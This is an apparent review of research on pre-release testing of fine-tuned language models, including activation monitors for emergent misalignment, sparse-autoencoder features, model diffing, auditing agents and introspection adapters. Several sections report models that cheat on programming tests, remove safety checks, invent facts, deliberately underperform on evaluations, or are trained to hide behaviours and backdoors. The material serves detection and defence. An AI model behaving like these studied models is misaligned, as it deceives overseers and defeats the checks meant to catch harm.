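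In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared a persona vector with their own monitor, which uses seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They computed each direction from five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, combined with 30 questions. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and recorded the shift along each direction. They measured at the last token of the prompt, so the model didn't have to write an answer and no judge had to score one.

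For each of four models with seven to nine billion weights, the researchers trained a regression to predict the share of misaligned answers from the shifts. The monitor flags a checkpoint if the prediction is above 6%. The training data came from LoRA runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, a partly harmful mixture and school mathematics. The researchers tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three other datasets. GPT-4o judged more than 6% of answers to be misaligned in 217 of those checkpoints.

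| What the monitor uses | Type of regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven directions | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Persona vector for evil | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the LoRA update | Random forest | 50.2% | 16.7% |

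A random forest averages many decision trees and can learn rules that a weighted sum can't express. Much of the good result comes from using the random forest, because with a linear regression the seven directions were slightly less accurate overall than the single persona vector. Gradient boosting, another non-linear method, wrongly flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints. The choice of traits also matters, because a random forest using seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

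The false alarm rate of 2.0% is less certain than 251 safe checkpoints would suggest. All 12 runs that stayed safe from start to finish used the same dataset of number sequences. The monitor flagged none of them, but with only 12 runs, the true false alarm rate per run could still be as high as 22%.

Nghiem and colleagues ran the control that Paul's test of adapter weights lacked. They trained each model on dangerous answers about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions with the same settings. The dangerous versions gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, and the harmless versions less than 0.5%. The harmless training also moved the activations, up to 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the harmless checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. The monitor must therefore respond to the content of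 the answers, not just to training itself.

The 6% threshold is high for a release test. Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code adapters gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time. This monitor would classify them as safe, but a developer with a two-point margin would want to block them. The monitor also must be trained on examples of damage. When the researchers removed all three harmful-advice datasets and the sports dataset from its training data, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

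### Features that respond to bad characters

Wang and colleagues did not choose the traits beforehand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million directions, called features, of which 64 are active on any one token. They had trained it on the base model behind GPT-4o, and they compared models in four steps:

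1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 open questions and average the activity of each feature.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether misaligned answers increase, and subtract it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether they decrease.
4. Read the documents that activate the remaining features most strongly, and name the features accordingly.

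This left ten features. The one with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm and satire. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, partly because the researchers had ranked the features using nine of the same misaligned models.

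OpenAI also mixed good and bad training examples, keeping the total at 6,000. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature rose substantially, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. OpenAI proposes using such features as an early-warning system.

Because this comparison uses finished models trained on different mixtures, it shows that the feature is more sensitive than the 44 questions, but not whether it rises earlier during training. Nghiem and colleagues measured timing in 24 runs that became dangerous. Their monitor raised an alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The monitor can therefore replace frequent behavioural tests and takes fewer resources, but it usually doesn't warn in advance.

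An alarm at 5% bad data could also be false, because the model may be safe enough to release. The best evidence that a rise in the toxic persona feature's activity can indicate real damage comes from a GPT-4o model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 solutions that cheated on programming tests, for instance by skipping them. It scored 0% on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Further tests found that the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it could not use, to remove safety checks, and to invent facts. A developer who had investigated the higher activity would have found these problems, which the 44 questions missed.

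The toxic persona feature also missed some bad behaviour. After short fine-tuning on some human-written datasets, GPT-4o gave slightly incoherent, misaligned answers while the feature showed little activity. The researchers think this behaviour has a different cause from emergent misalignment. A tester would need another measure, such as a coherence score, to catch it.

Some features are less active after a model becomes misaligned. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, found that the feature with the largest drop is normally most active at the token that starts the assistant's reply. Raising its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. A test that only looks for new harmful features would miss this drop, so a tester should rank decreases in feature activity as well as increases.

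### Whether misaligned models share a direction

If all misaligned models moved in the same direction, a tester could compute that direction once and use it for every update. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues computed a direction for each misaligned model by taking the difference between its activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Models trained on different bad advice gave similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from the activations of others made them more aligned.

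Nadaf found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct already contains a shared set of directions before any harmful training. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model raised its misaligned share to as much as 45.4%. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and all the results come from one model. They still suggest that a tester can find relevant directions by examining only the model before the update.

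Both results came from published models that were fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport, which are similar kinds of data. Li and colleagues extended the comparison to code and to a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music. They also rewrote advice as code without changing its content.

| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
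| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | The same medical advice, as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes, as code | −0.12 |

Some of the low cosines may be noise, because models trained on code-formatted data misbehave less and so give a weaker signal. But noise doesn't easily explain the results of the next experiment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. A tester who used the wrong model's direction as a reference could mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

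Nadaf found that code shared most of its directions with the other subjects, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding. The results may differ because Nadaf contrasted system prompts in the original model, whereas Li and colleagues extracted directions from fine-tuned models. Until someone compares the two methods on the same fine-tunes, a tester should use several references, including at least one in the format of the planned training data.

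### Adapter rank and misalignment

An adapter's rank might also affect how a model becomes misaligned. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested the idea, which Drake and Eberstadt share, that a low-rank update strengthens a general tendency to misbehave. If so, misalignment should peak at an intermediate rank, because an adapter with very low rank might learn almost nothing and one with very high rank would resemble full fine-tuning.

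Cundy, at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. The loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose, while average misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. But the misalignment rate was only around 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wishes and one about making money quickly. Cundy stored the model at lower precision for ranks above 192 because of limited memory, which could explain some of the decline in misalignment at high ranks.

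The results conflict with those of Drake and Eberstadt, who found the most misalignment at rank 1 and less as the rank increased to 64. Both studies found less misalignment at the highest ranks they tested, but neither identifies a safe rank. Cundy still found statistically significant misalignment at high ranks.

The direction of the change hardly depends on LoRA rank. Nghiem and colleagues found that one combination of their seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs, and that it stayed nearly the same at ranks 4, 16 and 128, with cosines of at least 0.94. Full fine-tuning on the two dangerous test datasets also moved the activations in nearly the same direction as LoRA. The shift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but was complete within 10 steps of full fine-tuning. The monitor still ranked full fine-tunes well (AUC 0.92 to 0.93), but with its LoRA threshold it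 missed over 21% of the dangerous checkpoints. A developer who switches to full fine-tuning can keep the directions but has to set a new threshold.

### Looking for changes that nobody has named

A tester who doesn't know which trait to look for can try to put the whole activation difference into words. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the averages into words, and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write.

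The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and the altered model wrote about tripling one's risk when asked for a joke. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because a model trained only on finance examples can reduce its loss by always representing finance, whatever the prompt. Across 33 fine-tunes of seven models, an AI agent with these results identified the general purpose of training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models.

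The traces were much weaker when training was broader. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training examples reduced them considerably, and the agents mostly failed when there were equal numbers of both. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A company that mixes general data into its fine-tuning to preserve the model's abilities would therefore also make this test less informative. A readable trace mainly reveals the subject of the training, which the company already knows, so it is more useful to someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger.

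*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) uses a network that describes an activation in sentences. The network received the difference between the activations of an original model and those of a copy trained to hide a secret word. For most such copies, its description contained the word. The most informative tokens came before the user's question, so the fine-tuned model did not have to answer anything. On emergent misalignment, the method did better than an approach with no access to activations, but worse than the best existing ones.

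*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' next-token probabilities instead of their activations. It identifies the tokens that most often have the largest changes, even on unrelated text. This could suit a tester whose provider reveals token probabilities but not internal states.

It is hard to say which of these methods would be best for a release decision. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that the published scores for the weight-difference monitor and for the method of Minder and colleagues are not comparable, since one is a count of flagged inputs and the other is a grade for a description of the model. False alarms have also received less attention than successes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a feature dictionary for comparing a model with its narrow fine-tune and says that it produces no false positives. But its comparison with other methods counts a false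 positive when a method finds no feature that changes the model's behaviour, which would be a miss in a release test.

A dictionary trained on both models can also introduce differences that aren't in the models themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial example in which the shared and separate factors were known. A gap between the two kinds of feature appeared with a small dictionary and disappeared with a larger one and fewer factors. A tester can check for such artefacts by running the same comparison on a few harmless fine-tunes of the incumbent.

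### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

All the methods that use directions or features from the incumbent assume that these still mean the same in the candidate. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable for brief fine-tuning, and suggest that longer training may need other tools. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far an activation has moved with

activation shift = (mean squared difference between the two models' activations) / σ²,

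where σ² is the typical spread of the original model's activations over neutral prompts. They first scale all activations to the same length. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as a change of prompt usually does. Their description network, trained only on the original models, also worked on light fine-tunes, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. A tester could calculate this ratio first and distrust the incumbent's directions if it is large.

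A more direct check is to add the direction to the candidate's activations and see whether the behaviour increases, then subtract it and see whether the behaviour decreases. If neither happens, a zero shift along that direction is weak evidence about the candidate's safety.

The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. When Li and colleagues appended one or a few random tokens to questions, the harmfulness of the answers varied widely. The shared misalignment direction predicted this variation fairly well for one model (a correlation of 0.69) but not at all for another (−0.06). Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise.

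Thresholds carry over even less reliably than directions. The random-forest monitor of Nghiem and colleagues, trained on the smaller models, missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. After recalibration on that model's own runs, it missed 16.4%. It also failed when fine-tuning started from an already misaligned model, and recalibration did not fix this. That failure is another reason to compare each candidate with the original model as well as with the incumbent.

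A measure also becomes less useful once a developer trains against it. Peng and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active when a model refuses harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty for changing those features:

penalty = average over harmful prompts of ‖z(current) − z(before)‖²,

where z lists the activity of the chosen features. The same quantity could serve as a release test, with a limit based on harmless updates that have passed behavioural tests. But a candidate trained with the penalty will score well on it even if its refusals have weakened in ways that those features don't capture, so the developer would need other features and prompts for the test.

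## An AI agent that audits the fine-tuned model

Activation tests check for traits the tester has chosen, and benchmarks use questions written in advance. A human investigator would read the training data, form a suspicion and test it on the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this job to an AI agent. They designed the audit for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, because these companies have the training data and both the incumbent and candidate models.

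### How the audit works

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, with no special training for the task. It could use six tools:

- reading the training examples, one at a time;
- a summary of the whole dataset, for which a smaller model checks every block of 100 examples and copies out the suspicious ones;
- sending the same prompt to the incumbent and the candidate;
- a benchmark, the 330 harmful prompts compiled by Qi and colleagues, which returns the harmful-response rate and all the answers;
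- a tailored benchmark, in which the agent changes the system prompt or the wording of the questions to resemble the training data;
- running Python code.

The agent uses the tools in any order, usually for about 20 turns. It then writes up its evidence and gives a risk score from 0 to 10, where 9 and 10 mean severe and systematic safety failures. The company blocks the model if the score reaches a threshold.

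Egler and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service. Eight reproduce attacks from earlier research. They trained the other five on harmless data: Alpaca, a similar collection called HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones per set. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits that reached the threshold when it was set so that 0%, 1% or 5% of benign-model audits also reached it.

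| Tools | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.76 |
| Prompts to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.56 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.85 |
| Data and prompts | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.79 |
| Data, prompts, benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.85 |
| Data, prompts, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.87 |
| Data, prompts, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.83 |
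| Data, prompts, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.81 |
| All six tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.81 |

Some models with harmful updates behave normally under standard prompts, so the plain benchmark can miss them. Prompting the model was nearly useless when the agent hadn't seen the training data, because it had no basis for choosing prompts. With the data, the agent could adapt its prompts, and it often explained correctly what an attack was meant to do.

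In another experiment, combining several audits also improved detection. Ten agents with only the data and the prompts audited each model, then an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. This raised the detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit with these tools cost about a dollar, so eleven cost much less than the study's average fine-tune, which cost $120.

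### Why more tools did not always help

An agent that could only read the training data achieved a higher AUC (0.85) than one with all six tools (0.81). More tools raised the scores of harmful models, but also those of some benign ones. An agent that can keep rewording its questions will eventually get a bad answer from almost any model, which Egler and colleagues accept as a limitation of their approach.

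Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *AuditBench*, with a newer agent and many more models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or flattering the user, and trained them not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

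The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it used only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model writes many different openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text outside the chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the technique was no better than chat. Some tools lowered the success rate, including one that pushed the model's activations towards honesty. The rate fell to 22.3% with that tool because models often admitted to faults they did not have. On the group of models that was hardest to audit, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

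Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why useful evidence did not lead to success. First, agents ignored tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. Second, tools distracted agents, so those given summaries from another automated tester questioned the model only about a third as often. Third, agents failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. When they audited a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code.

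A developer should therefore test a tool together with the agent that will use it. Some tools pass this test. *Diff Mining* reports that an agent given its lists of changed tokens was better at finding hidden objectives than an agent given the activation differences of Minder and colleagues, including in cases where the older method had failed.

The success rates from *AuditBench* don't carry over directly to a release decision. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms, and the agent knows there is something to find. The agent also gets ten guesses per audit, and nine can be wrong without penalty.

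### Benign models with high scores

Some of the high scores that Egler and colleagues count as errors were arguably right. In one audit, the agent made a lightly disguised request for ways to destroy property. The incumbent refused, but the model trained on Alpaca wrote a list. The Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. The agent also rated the educational code as risky because someone could misuse it, which is a matter of opinion. Its high scores for the protein model look clearly wrong, because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

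In this study, a model is benign if nobody trained it to do harm. A release decision depends less on that intention than on whether the harmful-response rate rose by more than the margin. Some of the five benign models may have exceeded a reasonable margin, and blocking those would not be a false alarm. A paired test of each model against its incumbent, on prompts fixed before the audit, would show which ones did. The agent's risk score can't show this, because nobody can convert a score of 7 into a percentage-point rise in harmful responses.

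Egler and colleagues say that their agent still has difficulty with subtle, unintended damage. If the threshold is high enough for the Alpaca model to pass, most careless updates with similar damage will also pass. This affects developers who worry about accidental damage more than those who worry about attackers.

### One false alarm in a hundred audits

With all six tools and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 harmful-model audits and one of the 100 benign ones, which gives the headline detection rate of 56.2% with 1% false alarms. With a threshold of 10, it would have flagged ten harmful-model audits and no benign ones. The detection rate at 1% false alarms therefore depends on the score of a single benign audit.

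Removing Python from the agent's tools lowers detection at 1% false alarms from 56.2% to 4.2%, although the AUC stays the same and detection at 5% false alarms hardly changes. Python can't plausibly matter that much, and a few more benign audits with top scores would be enough to explain the drop, so the result at 1% is fragile. The researchers also chose the threshold and the best of nine sets of tools using the same audits they report, which makes the headline figure optimistic.

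A larger problem is that the 100 audits cover only five benign models. Like rewordings of one prompt, twenty audits of the Alpaca model are not independent, because they all examine the same weights and training data. Statisticians call such observations clustered. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two audits of the same model, N audits with m audits per model carry as much information as

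N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 audits of five models, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent audits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |

Even 100 independent audits with one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%. To predict how the agent will treat the next customer's model, a company needs to consider the number of models tested more than the number of audits. Suppose the agent always flags one benign model in 25 and never flags the rest. Its false alarm rate is 4%, but there is an 82% chance that five randomly chosen benign models would include none that it flags.

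The agent did not regularly flag any of the five benign models at the chosen threshold. At 95% confidence, it could still regularly flag up to 45% of all benign models (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). The real share is probably much lower, especially since the researchers included some benign models because they were difficult, but five models are too few to show that it is as low as 1%.

The detection rate has the same weakness, because it averages over eight attacks. If audits of the same model always agreed, the rate's standard error would be about 18 percentage points. Egler and colleagues suspect that the agent recognised one kind of attack because its training data described that attack. An unpublished attack might be harder to detect.

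*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) gives an example of clustering. Its automated audit looks for models that insert content chosen by an attacker when doing one kind of task, such as writing verse. It finds the three tasks on which the candidate's next-token probabilities differ most from the incumbent's, then searches the candidate's answers for recurring words that the incumbent never used. The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models, including 45 of the 53 on which the attack had worked well.

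They also ran the audit on 30 clean models with three random seeds, and it flagged the same clean model every time. That model had picked up the phrase "make sure" from its harmless training data, so further audits would probably flag it as well. The three flags should therefore count as one false alarm in 30 models, which puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 15%. Treating them as three false alarms in 90 independent audits would give a limit of about 8%.

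Sun and colleagues also found that searching more tasks caused more false alarms. When they examined all 141 tasks instead of the three most changed ones, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Comparing the candidate with the incumbent reduced false alarms. In a separate experiment, the search wrongly flagged at least one task for 28 of the 30 clean models without the comparison and for none with it.

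### What it would take to show a rate of 1%

A credible study would audit many benign models, each from a different customer and dataset, and count each model once. If the agent flagged none of 299 such models, the developer could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%. But an agent with a true false alarm rate of 0.5% would flag none of 299 models only 22% of the time. To give that agent about an 80% chance of passing, the study would need roughly 2,000 models and allow up to 12 false alarms.

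The researchers should first choose the tools and the threshold using other models. Repeated audits of one model can't replace audits of new models, but they are useful for measuring how consistent the agent is, or when the company will combine several audits into one verdict.

The benign models should also include close matches to the harmful ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* trained a control for every backdoored model on the same prompts with normal answers. Comparing the backdoored models with the base model produced two apparent detections, but both also appeared in the controls, so ordinary fine-tuning had caused them. The educational code used by Egler and colleagues is such a control for two of their eight attacks, which used similar insecure code without the teaching context. Their HelpSteer model is a partial control for two more attacks, whose training data they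 adapted from HelpSteer. The other four attacks have no such control.

Making 299 new fine-tunes at $120 each would cost about $36,000. A fine-tuning provider could avoid this cost by auditing its customers' finished models and having people investigate each one the agent flags. Even a proven false-positive rate of 1% might not be low enough for automatic blocking, because if only 1% of jobs were harmful, about 64% of the flags would be false.

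### What the training data can show

Training data show what the training rewarded, so they are evidence about a finished update. In the results above, the tool for reading them was the most informative single tool by AUC. The summary tool helped because an agent that reads a few examples at a time can miss the important part of a large file.

Other researchers try to predict the damage from the data before training. *DataShield* measures how far each example would shift the model's activations along a direction associated with compliance, and filters out the examples that shift them most. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) uses keyword searches and a language model's reading of the data as baselines for predicting unintended behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a judge sees only the dataset and has to list the likely changes in a model trained on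 it, including changes on prompts unrelated to the data.

Such predictions can prevent a bad training run, but they can't replace testing the candidate model. Fraser and colleagues trained models on identical data with different seeds and got clearly different harmful-response rates. The attack that Egler and colleagues found hardest to detect used training data with no readable hint of harm. When the agent did flag that model, it had often mistaken a harmless instruction in the data for an attack. The data are most useful for forming suspicions that the agent can then test on the model.

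A stranger's data could also contain text meant to mislead the agent that reads it. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a skilled attacker might succeed.

Without the fine-tuning data, an auditor has to infer the change from the models' behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two methods of describing how a fine-tuned model's answers differ from the original's. Both methods recognised a model that gives harmful advice. For a model trained to assume that the user is a woman, both missed the assumption and reported shorter, less detailed answers and occasional failures. These were real side effects of the training, and they may matter as much to a release decision as the behaviour the researchers were looking for.

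### Asking the model what changed

An auditor could also ask the candidate how training has changed it. Models answer such questions unreliably, so Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a LoRA adapter to improve the answers. They made several hundred fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter that makes all of them describe their own behaviour. The same adapter then goes onto a new fine-tune of that base model. In each adapted layer the output becomes

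Wx + ΔWx + B′A′x,

where ΔW is the update under test and B′A′ is the introspection adapter, which is the same for every model.

With this tool, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded in 59% of audits. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, which would leave this tool almost no advantage. On nine models with a hidden willingness to answer harmful requests, a summary of the adapter's reports identified the problem in 57.8% of attempts, with five guesses per attempt.

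The adapter has a high false alarm rate, as the researchers acknowledge, so a single report of a hidden behaviour is weak evidence. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to make it report one of them anyway. In another test, 33.0% of answers from two models that deliberately underperformed on evaluations reported something like this, but so did 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours.

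Those experiments all used behaviours that someone had trained in on purpose. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied side effects, which is closer to what most developers need. They downloaded 213 public adapters and measured how each had changed its base model's answers to 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories. They then trained introspection adapters to report whether a fine-tune had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. Their own design gives the introspection adapter the original layer's output and the update's contribution as separate inputs. The table shows how often the reports were correct for fine-tunes not used in training.

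| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| Classifier that reads the activations | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| Adapter by Yoshida and colleagues | 72.6% | 60.6% |

Asking the model directly did worse than guessing among the three answers. The best adapter scored seven or eight points higher than always giving the most common answer. But it did no better than the classifier on either model when the three answers were weighted equally, so part of its advantage comes from favouring the common answer.

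Yoshida and colleagues dealt with one kind of clustering by keeping all adapters from the same uploader on the same side of the train-test split, so that near-copies of a training adapter could not appear in the test set. But only about a tenth of the 213 adapters were in the test set, and each supplied results for several categories. With roughly 20 independent models across the two families, an eight-point advantage could still be luck.

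The method might be useful for deciding which of many fine-tunes to test first, but it is far from accurate enough to decide whether to release one. Training it also requires benchmarking a large number of fine-tunes, which is the work it is supposed to save.

### Training the candidate a little further

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour by how quickly a model learns it. The tester trains a copy of the candidate on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but lets only a small, randomly chosen share p of the weights change. A model that already behaves this way in some situations should need less training to do so everywhere. The result is

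R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this restricted training, and e(1) is the same after training with all the adapter's weights free to change.

Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter's weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. R was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search of prompts had never found in the model. The method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10% to 20% of the weights trained. The training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly, so the tester doesn't have to guess the exact behaviour.

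The seven models all showed their behaviour clearly, and the researchers did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. They report no false alarm rate. The tester needs to suspect a particular behaviour beforehand. The tester also needs to choose a suitable p, because the difference disappears when too few or too many weights can change. In one experiment, a model with a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished learned that behaviour no faster than the other models did.

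When testing an update with this method, the developer can train the incumbent in the same way as a control. If the candidate learns to answer harmful requests much faster than the incumbent, it may have a hidden tendency to answer them, or it may be fragile, like the models Bakman and colleagues built to answer safely until one more training step. A hidden tendency would be a reason to block the release. Fragility matters mainly if the developer, or anyone else with the weights, is going to train the model again.
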